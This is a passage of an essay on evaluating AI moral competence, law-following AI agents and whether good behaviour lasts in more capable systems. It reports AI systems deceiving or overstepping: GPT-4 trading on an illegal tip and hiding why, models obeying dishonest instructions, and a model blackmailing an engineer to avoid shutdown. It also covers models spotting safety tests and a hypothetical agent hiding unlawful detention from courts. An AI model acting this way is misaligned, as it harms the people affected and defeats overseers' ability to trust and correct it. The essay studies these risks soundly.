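Sanwoolu gave one case to Gemini, Google's language model. Harry has baked bread in an inefficient oven, and Sanwoolu asked Gemini to imagine itself as a Kantian and state Harry's maxim. Gemini answered that the maxim might be to bake in such an oven despite the energy it wastes, and that this fails because resources would run out if everyone did the same. When Sanwoolu asked for other maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry might not be able to afford a better oven, or might intend to find a more sustainable solution later.

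Sanwoolu points out that Gemini mostly cited bad consequences, whereas Kant looked for a contradiction in what the person wills. She calls Gemini's sensitivity to the facts "at best, a simulation". We can't conclude much about current models from one conversation about an oven with a 2024 model. But Gemini did raise a relevant possibility that nobody had mentioned, which was that Harry might be poor.

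The bigger limitation is that Gemini was describing Harry's maxims. For Kant, a maxim is the principle on which someone acts. The claims agent could write a faultless maxim about honesty and then hold back the letter only because it contained the words "slow leak". To show that the agent acts on this maxim, a researcher would have to change the reason the agent gives and check that its decision changes too.

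### Judging a model by how wise it sounds

The best-known early experiments asked ordinary people to judge a model's moral answers. In 2024, the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified moral Turing test with 299 American adults. The participants read pairs of short comments on various misdeeds, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Before learning that a computer had written any of the comments, they rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then asked them to identify the computer's comments. They did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed to pass for a person, possibly because its comments seemed too good.

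In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues made a harder comparison, between the advice of a newer model, GPT-4o, and that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

Both studies measured what people thought of the writing. Readers may reward a confident tone or tidy organisation, which a wrong answer can also have. They may also credit fluent text with more thought than went into it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the tendency to perceive a mind behind such text "linguistic pareidolia", after the way people see faces in clouds. The experiments do refute the prediction that machines could never give moral advice that people would respect, but they don't show whether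 a model should help a hospital decide who gets a kidney.

### Marking the reasoning

A better test examines how the model reached its answer. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing their importance, saying what reasons they provide, combining these into a coherent judgment, and noticing when important information is missing. The paper criticizes most tests for using prepackaged stories that point out the moral issue. A real claims file doesn't point it out, and the plumber's report may be one of sixty attachments.

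Kilov and colleagues found that leading models generally did better on standard stories than people without training in ethics. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people.

The most ambitious test of moral reasoning is MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025. It has 1,000 dilemmas, each with a marking scheme in which professional philosophers list what a good analysis should contain. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, present it as a way to tell coherent moral reasoning from surface compliance. The model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second language model decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion. The criteria carry different weights. For the slow-leak letter, an analysis might earn points for noting that the letter would deceive the claimant and lose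 points for advising the agent to delete the plumber's report.

Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent on the test, which looked disappointing. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) suspected that the test was at fault. They gave the models the same task as the philosophers, which was to write a marking scheme for each of 100 dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' scheme each model's scheme covered.

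| Model | Share of the philosophers' scheme that the model's scheme covered | Score for the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (small) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can evidently identify many considerations that they leave out of their answers. An analysis doesn't have to mention everything, so Zhu and Lazar are right that leaving something out doesn't prove that a model can't identify it. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, listed almost as many of the philosophers' points as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, yet its analyses scored more than 17 points lower. It seems fairly easy to list things that could matter in a dilemma, and much harder to pick the ones that matter most and build an argument from them.

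Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' schemes contained 2.26 times as many distinctive points as the philosophers'. Many of these were about how to write a good analysis, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some may not be moral considerations. The philosophers had slightly more distinctive points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878), but the models had far more about deception and manipulation (185 to 23), which is encouraging if a claims agent needs to notice lies.

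In their last experiment, Zhu and Lazar checked 11,450 criteria from MoReBench's marking schemes. The philosophers had been instructed to include only what most good answers would contain, but by Zhu and Lazar's count, 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule. For example, a criterion might require a solution to be both suitable and humane, so an analysis that discussed only one of these would get no marks for it. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the criteria that broke the rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

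This shows that a score of 70 per cent was poor evidence that models reason badly about ethics, but it doesn't show that they reason well. Any exam gets easier if someone relaxes the marking. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the test could barely separate a model that can run on a laptop from one of the best models of early 2026. Language models also rewrote the criteria and marked the answers. No humans sat the same exam, so, as Zhu and Lazar admit, we can't say whether even 60 per cent is above or below the human standard.

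These are among the newest results on capable models, though developers have already released stronger ones. The disagreement is partly about definitions. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that researchers reach different conclusions because each test defines moral competence in its own way.

### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A student who copies the answers to a maths exam performs well, but his score doesn't show that he can do maths.

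The distinction matters most when a model makes decisions that no tester foresaw. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the roadmap's co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, gives the example of a model that allocates organ transplants. The hospital can check the model's answers to a few thousand past cases, but it also needs a reason to trust its answer to the next one. According to the roadmap, proof of competence is probably the best reason it could have.

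Right answers are weak evidence of moral competence, partly because a model may be imitating. The roadmap calls this the facsimile problem, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as copying the surface form of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, including many discussions of the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A tester could change the story so that the five people are already dead. A model that still recommends diverting the trolley to save them is repeating the usual discussion, while an answer that accounts for the change shows at least that the model is responding to the details of the case.

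It is less clear how far this worry goes. Suppose a model responded to every change that mattered and to no others, through years of new cases. It would be strange to call its judgment mere imitation, even though it might still lack feeling and therefore, some philosophers would say, full moral understanding. Everyone learns moral reasoning partly by copying, and we stop calling it copying when a child can handle cases that her parents never discussed.

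Current models don't meet that standard, because irrelevant wording can change their answers. Zhu and Lazar cite experiments by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even where the right answer was fairly clear. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that most of the models they tested were biased toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas. Such a model could answer "no" both when asked whether to send a letter and when asked whether to hold it back.

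A model may also switch between moral outlooks. A model with users in many countries will encounter most of the disagreements people have about ethics. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models agreed with people when people agreed with each other. When people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values.

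Whether a model should give a single answer to a moral question that divides the public depends on its job. A judge has to give one ruling, and so does an AI agent that decides claims. An adviser who presents one side of an open question as the only reasonable view is misleading people. In either job, a model should not change its moral outlook depending on who is asking. If the claims agent prioritizes rights when the claimant writes to it and total welfare when the finance department does, its decisions will depend on who wrote last.

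### Two prompts and a dead dog

A tester might check the claims agent for this kind of weakness with two prompts. The first contains the woman's policy, the plumber's report of a burst pipe and the company's instruction to send the slow-leak letter, and the agent must decide whether to send it. The second is identical except that the plumber has added a line to his report: "Sorry about the handwriting, my dog died this morning."

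The dog's death is sad, but it has no bearing on whether the company may deceive the claimant, so a competent agent should treat the two prompts alike. Since a model's answers can vary from run to run, the tester gives it each prompt a hundred times. Suppose the agent refuses to send the letter 98 times when the prompt doesn't mention the dog and 70 times when it does. A tester who used only the first prompt would report an almost perfect score and miss that adding one irrelevant sentence leads the agent to deceive 28 more claimants in every hundred.

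Stability alone would not prove competence, because an agent that refused to send any letter to anybody would be perfectly stable. So the tester also needs a third prompt with a relevant change. In this one, the plumber's report describes a slow leak. The letter is now true, and the agent should send it. Three imaginary agents might do as follows:

| | Refusals: original prompt | Refusals: dog added | Refusals: report describes a slow leak |
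|---|---|---|---|
| Competent agent | 98 | 97 | 2 |
| Distractible agent | 98 | 70 | 2 |
| Agent that refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the original prompt, the agent that refuses everything gets the best score.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that varies the moral concern and the social setting, and checks whether a model keeps picking out the same moral features when only irrelevant details change. In MoReBench, one language model marks another, and we can trust the marks only if the marker is competent, which nobody has yet established. The proposed test avoids this problem because a tester only has to compare the answers to see whether an irrelevant detail changed the decision.

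Someone still has to decide which details are irrelevant, and that takes moral judgment. The dog would matter if the agent were writing to thank the plumber. But people who disagree about the right answer to a dilemma can often agree on which details are irrelevant.

People fail such tests too. Even professional philosophers judge some dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them. So an agent that is occasionally distracted may still have some moral competence. The insurer should want to know whether its human claims handlers would do better with the same files.

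An agent could pass all of these tests and still not know what its values require. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on whether models share human priorities and neglected whether models can work out what those priorities entail in practice. The claims agent may care about honesty and refuse every false letter. But suppose the flood also ruined the woman's carpet, which her policy covers, and she has forgotten to claim for it. Does honesty require the agent to tell her? In some places the law decides this for the insurer. Elsewhere it depends on the judgment of the person or AI system handling the claim.

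## Whether AI agents will obey the law and respect human rights

If a law obliges the insurer to tell the woman about her carpet, the claims agent only has to know and obey the law, without working out what honesty requires. Perhaps developers could build agents that obey the law and leave the harder moral questions to legislators. This would prevent much harm, but an agent can obey the law for bad reasons, and some laws let people do terrible things to each other.

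### Obeying a law and respecting a right

An agent conforms to a law if its actions are legal, whatever its reasons. It follows a law because it is the law when it treats the rule itself as a reason to obey, and so would obey even if nobody could check. It respects a person's right if it treats the right as a limit on what it may do to her, even when crossing that limit would be useful and legal.

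Conforming to the law, taking the law as a reason to act, and respecting human rights are different things, and none guarantees another. An insurer's AI agent that pays a valid claim only because an auditor will read the file conforms to the law, but does not act because of it. An agent that does act because of the law may still misread a statute and break it by sending a notice a day late. If the small print lawfully allows the insurer to read a claimant's private messages, an agent can read them, obey every law for its own sake and still fail to respect her privacy. And if a new statute ordered insurers to give the police the address of every customer from a persecuted minority, an agent that respected those customers' rights would have to break the law.

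### Two hundred passengers

Suppose a health agency uses an AI agent to manage outbreaks, and the agent can give orders to the agency's staff. A dangerous lung infection has spread on a train, and any of the 200 passengers may be carrying it. The agent estimates that ten people will die if the agency only sends out advice, seven if it pays the passengers to stay at home, since some would go out anyway, and four if it locks them all up for three weeks without a hearing.

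Detention saves six more lives than sending advice, or one for every 33 people detained. It saves only three more than paying people to stay at home, or one for every 67 detained.

Three hypothetical agents all want fewer people to die. The first cares about nothing else. The second also follows the law because it is the law, and the third treats the right to a hearing as a limit on what it may do.

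| | Statute permits detention without a hearing | Statute forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | Detains them (4 deaths) | Detains them if it expects to get away with it (4 deaths) |
| Follows the law | Detains them (4 deaths) | Pays them to stay at home (7 deaths) |
| Respects the right to a hearing | Pays them to stay at home (7 deaths) | Pays them to stay at home (7 deaths) |

The agent that minimises deaths takes the statute into account only if breaking it could lead to more deaths. Suppose a court might free everyone at once, and the frightened passengers would then avoid doctors, so that 12 people died. If the probability of this is *p*, detention leads to 4(1 − *p*) + 12*p* expected deaths, which is 4 + 8*p*. That is fewer than seven if *p* is below 37.5 per cent. So the agent obeys the statute only if the courts are likely enough to step in, and it has a reason to hide the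 detention from them, because that lowers *p*.

When the statute permits detention but doesn't require it, the law-following agent detains the passengers because it aims to save lives. When the statute forbids detention, the agent obeys, and by its own estimate three people die as a result. Defenders of law-following agents have to accept this, but they can reply that the estimate is the agency's own and that a hearing is one of the few places where somebody could challenge it.

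The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to detain people to stop an infectious disease from spreading, but it gives detainees the right to have a court decide quickly whether their detention is lawful. This right does not guarantee release, so the third agent could ask a court to detain the passengers who test positive. At the hearing, a passenger who had sat alone in an empty carriage could tell the judge that.

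The people who would die also have rights, including the right to life. Whether the first agent respects rights best by saving the most lives depends on whether we treat rights as a goal or as limits, a distinction made by the philosopher Robert Nozick. An agent whose goal was to minimize rights violations would imprison 200 people without a hearing to prevent 300 such imprisonments elsewhere. An agent that treated the right as a limit would refuse. If rights are limits, the right to life obliges the agency to protect people by acceptable means, but does not entitle them to have strangers locked up.

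The limit can have exceptions. Many people who believe in rights would allow detention if it would save 10,000 lives, and human-rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in a grave emergency. An agent that makes exceptions only when a very large number of lives is at stake still differs from one that minimises deaths, because the first agent won't imprison 200 people to save three.

### The proposal for law-following AI

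In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones, so the insurer's agent could not cut costs by sending false letters. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law for its boss whenever it expects this to be advantageous.

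A henchman resembles the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897. The bad man cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. The agent that minimises deaths treats the law the same way, though its intentions are good. O'Keefe and colleagues would prefer an agent that behaves like someone who takes what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. Such a person uses legal rules to guide and judge conduct, though she need not think the rules are morally good. The proposal requires only that the agent obey the law as reliably as she does, including when nobody is watching. Philosophers can still argue about whether a machine could really take the internal point of view.

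The case is strongest for governments. A president who wants to become a dictator currently needs soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out his orders, and some may refuse on principle or because they fear prison. AI henchmen do not fear prison, and if they replaced these people, the president would need far fewer people to cooperate with him.

In the online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal, a critic asked why an agent needs the law at all, since an agent that does what humans prefer will obey any obviously good law anyway. But an agent usually works for particular humans, and in this case the president's preferences are the problem.

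O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly. An agent would become a "legal actor", with legal duties and actions that count in law as its own. It would not become a legal person, which also has rights. Babies have legal rights but hardly any legal duties, but it is much rarer to have duties without rights. The precedent that O'Keefe and colleagues mention is slavery, which they reject as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a less troubling comparison in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that have no legal personality.

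O'Keefe and colleagues use an example to argue that the duty to obey the law should fall on AI agents as well as their makers. A prisoner in the United States needs medicine every day for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights statute, and the state will probably pay. But if the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner can't sue it, because the statute covers only "persons". He can't sue the medical staff either, because the forged note deceived them. Some states also have strong legal protection against lawsuits, so he could be left with permanently damaged eyesight and no compensation.

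This is a good argument for using only wardens, human or artificial, that would refuse to forge the note, but a weaker one for giving the software duties of its own. A duty would not give the agent money to pay the prisoner, and legislators could solve that problem by letting prisoners sue the state. O'Keefe and colleagues also imagine a knife that could detect when someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade. They think it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. But a law requiring manufacturers to sell only such knives would save the same lives.

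Participants at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge worried that duties for AI agents could also draw attention away from the companies that build them (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Under the original proposal, though, developers and users should have a duty to make sure their agents follow the law, so the agents' duties would add to theirs. Other participants thought the proposal gave agents too few rights. To judge fairly whether an agent broke the law, a court might have to give it some, such as the right to a lawyer and an appeal.

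Many laws also depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires an intention to deceive. Half the participants would identify a human being's intention by what the person actually experienced, and half by whatever best explained the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most participants preferred some version of the second approach, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance. A court using that approach could find that the claims agent intended to deceive the claimant without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

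Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents in the common-law sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that the conduct of AI systems will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. Recent statutes in California and New York already describe AI conduct in this way, referring to the risk that an AI model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

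### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

Laws often leave the difficult part to judgment. A health statute might allow "reasonable measures" against an epidemic, and the law of war forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage, but nobody has a formula for deciding what is reasonable or excessive.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might work out what the law requires by predicting how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore some ways of winning a case, such as bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or persuading the president to issue a pardon. They acknowledge that this method works badly for the many rules that bind governments but never reach a court.

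It also leaves open how sure the agent must be that an action is lawful. Suppose the health agency's agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a court would uphold the detention. If it acts whenever it is more likely than not to be right, it will go ahead despite a 40 per cent chance of unlawfully imprisoning 200 people. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risks, and it would be sensible to allow only small ones where a mistake would be serious. Wrongly detaining passengers for three weeks would be serious because it can't be undone, unlike the insurer's late notice, which is easily corrected.

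In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) answer the objection that law is vague by pointing out that all rules in ordinary language are vague, including those that AI companies write for their models. The law at least has precedents, methods of interpretation and courts that can settle a dispute. This is a good reason to prefer law to a company's list of principles, but it is less reassuring to someone who would rather leave the decision to a human official. An official who misreads a statute causes mistakes in one office, whereas thousands of copies of an agent might all misread it in the same way. Getting every copy to accept one judge's reading would make that judge very powerful, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges hear such cases.

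The objection that AI systems don't know the law well enough to obey it is becoming weaker. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, though language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher on the test than GPT-3.5, according to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues. In law-school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a model that knows the law is not necessarily disposed to obey it, and could use that knowledge to help someone break it.

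An agent could also be too obedient. Most people approve of speed limits but would dislike a car that enforced them perfectly, and legislators write some rules without expecting strict enforcement. A weapon that wrongly refused to fire at a lawful target could get allied soldiers killed. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic rules about compensating people for harm, rather than asking for perfect obedience to every law.

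It is harder to decide which law an agent should follow when the laws of different countries conflict. If a woman in Spain files a claim with an Irish insurer whose agent runs on a server in Virginia, which country's law should the agent follow? Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the laws of the place where the agent operates, the developer's or user's country, and the country where the people it affects live. Legal systems already have principles for deciding which country's law applies. Developers could give the agent those principles, along with an up-to-date collection of each country's laws, and test whether it chooses correctly.

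That would settle many cases, but not one where two countries' laws both applied and one required the insurer to hand over a document that the other required it to keep secret. The agent would then have to stop and ask a human lawyer, who might have no good answer either. It also matters who decides which country's law applies in unclear cases, because a developer that could choose freely would be tempted to pick the country with the most lenient laws.

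Unjust laws are the most serious difficulty for law-following agents. In 1850 the United States Congress passed a law that required citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and a law-following agent in a northern police station would have helped. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law sometimes compels people to act immorally, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They defend law as the most legitimate set of values in a republic, because elected representatives make it and courts can strike it down. They leave open whether an agent should also have other constraints or do its own moral reasoning. Kolt and colleagues likewise treat law as a minimum, and their case for it assumes legitimate institutions.

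These replies work much better for laws that permit a wrong than for laws that command one. If the statute permits the health agency to detain people without a hearing, the agent can decline and still obey the law, but if it commands the detention, an agent that respects the right has to disobey.

One compromise is to build agents that may refuse to take part in a serious wrong but may not otherwise resist the law, for example by falsifying records or locking officials out of their computers. If such agents had existed in 1850, they could have refused to help catch people fleeing slavery, and the police would have had to catch them themselves. Most of us accept this kind of refusal from a conscientious objector. The compromise also limits the damage if an agent's moral judgment is bad, since people can still do the job without the agent.

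### Who has human-rights duties

Human-rights treaties bind states, which must not violate people's rights and must protect them from others who would. Companies are covered by the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm it is involved in, even where the local government fails in its own duties. The company should investigate how its business could affect people's rights, act on what it finds and help provide a remedy when things go wrong. The Principles are not a treaty and are not legally binding in themselves, though some countries have since made parts of them compulsory.

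So the state owes the 200 passengers a hearing, whether it uses a human official or a machine to manage the outbreak. The company that sold the agent should have checked beforehand whether it would lock people up without a hearing. Neither duty depends on whether the machine is a moral agent.

In a weak sense, for the machine to have such a duty too would mean only that it reliably acts within the limit. Developers can aim for this now. Kolt and colleagues report that Anthropic's original constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although the revised version does not.

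If an AI agent had human rights duties in the full sense, a passenger could demand a hearing from the machine itself, and the machine would wrong her if it refused. *AI and the future of IR*, a 2024 paper on international relations, examines what a machine would need to bear duties as people and formal organisations do, and concludes that present machines lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires. A machine might also be unable to make the amends that a duty-bearer owes after a violation. The health agency's agent could release the passenger, explain its mistake and treat later passengers properly, but she would still need the state to compensate her for lost wages unless the agent had money of its own.

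A machine can therefore partly respect rights before anyone agrees that it has duties. A tester could check for this by varying the case. If the agent refuses to detain people to save three lives but detains them to save four, it is probably giving their right little weight against other benefits. If it refuses at both numbers, and agrees once a court has heard the passengers, it is at least treating the hearing as a requirement for detention.

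### Lawful weapons

People most often ask whether a machine can comply with the law when the machine is a weapon. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that we should instead ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. She thinks a decade of research on the responsibility gap has failed to close it. Attention has gone instead to whether systems meet legal requirements, and she argues that "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those they use it on and see them as human beings rather than data points. In an earlier essay, *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she warns that if militaries lose the habit of ethical thinking, the rest of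 public life may lose it too.

An autonomous weapon could comply with the law and still lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose an army launches 100 lawful air strikes a year, which kill 20 civilians in all. It then buys an autonomous weapon that halves the number of civilian deaths per strike. Because the weapon is cheap and puts no pilots at risk, the army now launches 500 strikes a year and kills 50 civilians. A lawyer who reviewed each strike might find nothing wrong. The law of war mostly regulates how armies use weapons in individual attacks, and does not address whether a weapon makes war more tempting.

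But this is a reason to ask Schwarz's question as well as the legal one. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drones flew beyond their operators' control, using software that had learned to find fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett says treating every fuel canister as a target probably amounts to a war crime. Asking the legal question reveals a fault that someone could have corrected before the attack, whatever the long-term effect of such weapons. But that question would not have been enough by itself, since a drone that aimed only at lawful targets could also have miscalculated its path.

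### What agents do under orders

O'Keefe and colleagues fear that machines would obey orders that human officials would refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In one task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more by reporting a higher number. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so someone who always reports a six gains an average of 2.5 points a roll by lying.

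The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* describes experiments in which participants could have a machine report a number instead of reporting it themselves. Some had to tell the machine exactly what to report, while others chose the examples it would learn from or set a general goal somewhere between honesty and profit. Participants asked for more cheating when they could get it without spelling it out, whether they chose to delegate or had to. Similarly, an insurance manager who would never write "lie to the customer" might write "cut costs". An agent that refused only openly illegal orders would not protect the customer from this manager, so it matters that a law-following agent would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a legal order.

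Köbis and colleagues then compared language models with human agents who received written instructions from other people. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A warning that forbade the specific kind of cheating made this less common but usually didn't eliminate it. The models are now old, and misreporting a die roll for small sums is not a serious crime, so the experiments don't show how often a current agent would break the law. They do show that a machine may carry out some dishonest instructions that human staff would have refused, and that the people who replaced the staff may not notice. A warning about one kind of cheating is also easier to follow than the law, since the agent doesn't have to work out what is forbidden.

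O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5, which refused between 85 and 99 per cent of requests that broke the company's content rules and complied with between 71 and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. Because the rules were OpenAI's own, the figures are only indirect evidence about obeying the law. A refusal rate of 85 per cent also gives less protection than it seems to, because an official whose illegal order is refused can rephrase it. If he rephrases it up to four times and each attempt is independent, the chance that the agent refuses all five is 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent, so the agent complies 56 per cent of the time. At a refusal rate of 99 per cent, it complies about 5 per cent of the time.

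An agent may also break the law without being ordered to. Kolt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 worked as a simulated stock trader for a struggling firm. Its manager pressed it for better results, and it then received a merger tip that it could not legally use. It often traded on the tip and hid the real reason from the manager, though nobody had told it to do either.

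Direct tests of whether AI agents obey the law are scarcer than tests of their legal skill. Passing a law exam would not show whether an agent building a website would copy someone else's photographs. Kolt and colleagues mention several compliance tests that cover particular laws, such as the European Union's rules on data protection and AI. They call for broader tests that measure agents' behavior over a whole task and compare it with that of human workers doing similar tasks.

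In the health agency example, a tester could start with the statute that forbids detention, then tell the agent that someone will erase all its records tonight. An agent that follows the law because it is law would still pay the passengers to stay at home, while a henchman might now detain them. But the test works only if the agent believes the story, and Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes recognise a safety test.

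## Whether good behaviour would last in more capable systems

An agent that recognises a safety test can behave well during the test and badly afterwards. A more capable agent would probably recognise more tests, and it would also be better at hiding what it had done. Suppose the claims agent has refused to send dishonest letters for a year, and the software company offers the insurer a much more intelligent version. Should the insurer expect the new version to refuse as well?

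Some philosophers would expect good behaviour to last, because a more rational agent would see more clearly why it shouldn't lie. Others think intelligence only helps an agent get whatever it already wants, in which case its good behaviour depends on what its developers have trained it to want.

### Hume, Kant and intelligent machines

David Hume argued that reason cannot set our aims. We use it to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but our passions determine what we want. For example, he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. That preference would be appalling, but someone could have it without making any mistake about logic or the facts.

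The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues similarly in *The Superintelligent Will* that machines with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so he isn't claiming that such a machine would be wise. He also argues that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as getting electricity and computers and avoiding being switched off. He calls this instrumental convergence. The pi machine could therefore harm people while pursuing these intermediate goals, even if it had no hostility towards them.

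Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. It starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need too much computing power to build. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, predicts the results of each possible action and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Changing what earns the reward does not make AIXI any worse at predicting. Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could also combine great intelligence with almost any goal. He then argues that if people can build machines as intelligent as humans, they can give them a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligent machine people might build, directly or indirectly.

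The same training gives a language model its knowledge and its habits, and the model has no separate part that holds a goal. It may therefore be harder to change one without changing the other. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. This is a claim about which agents are possible, so it is little evidence about the systems people actually build.

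Kant thought that reason does more than serve our desires. Someone who wanted to reassure the insurer might build on his test for maxims as follows:

1. A fully rational agent acts only on principles that it could will everyone to act on.
2. Nobody could will that all insurers lie to claimants for money, since the lies would stop working.
3. Therefore, a fully rational agent would not lie to claimants for money.
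4. More intelligent machines will be closer to full rationality.
5. Therefore, more intelligent machines will be less likely to lie to claimants for money.

The fourth premise is not Kant's, and he gives some reason to doubt it. He thought ordinary people could tell what duty requires without being clever, so making a machine cleverer might not bring it closer to doing its duty.

A Humean would reject the first premise. Suppose the agent wants to close the file and reasons that a lie would close it. If it claimed that this wish gave it a *right* to lie, it would have to grant the same right to a claimant who wanted money. But if it claims no right and simply wants the file closed, it has not contradicted itself.

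Kantians can reply that anyone who chooses an aim treats it as worth pursuing, and so has to explain why other people's aims are not. That may be true of people, but a chess program selects moves without treating checkmate as worth anything. Kantians could say that the program doesn't really choose. But a much more intelligent machine might not really choose either, in which case their argument would not apply to it.

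### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A machine could also recognise a moral requirement and ignore it. A man may sincerely believe that he ought to visit his father and still spend Sunday watching television. Kant held that morality takes the form of a command for us because we can be tempted to disobey it, and that a perfectly good will would need no commands.

Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If they are right, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths, then there could not be a brilliant machine that was completely indifferent to morality, though Bostrom considers one possible. But the motivation might be too weak to change what the machine does. The man on the sofa may be somewhat motivated to visit his father and still not go, and the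 pi machine might feel a slight reluctance to take a hospital's electricity and take it anyway. Bostrom adds that a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty makes moral knowledge motivating.

We can already see something like this gap in language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a fictional test in which a model reads a company's email and learns that an engineer called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut it down. In a typical bad answer, the model notes that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" but decides to do it anyway, because its instructions gave it a goal that it could not pursue after a shutdown. The model noticed the moral consideration but gave it too little weight, so a better score on a test of moral reasoning might not have prevented the blackmail.

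A Kantian can say that this model was not fully rational. That fits the evidence, but it would fit any other misbehaviour equally well. If we can tell that a machine is fully rational only by checking whether it behaves morally, the insurer can't use Kant's theory to predict what the new version will do.

### Human rights and machines better than us

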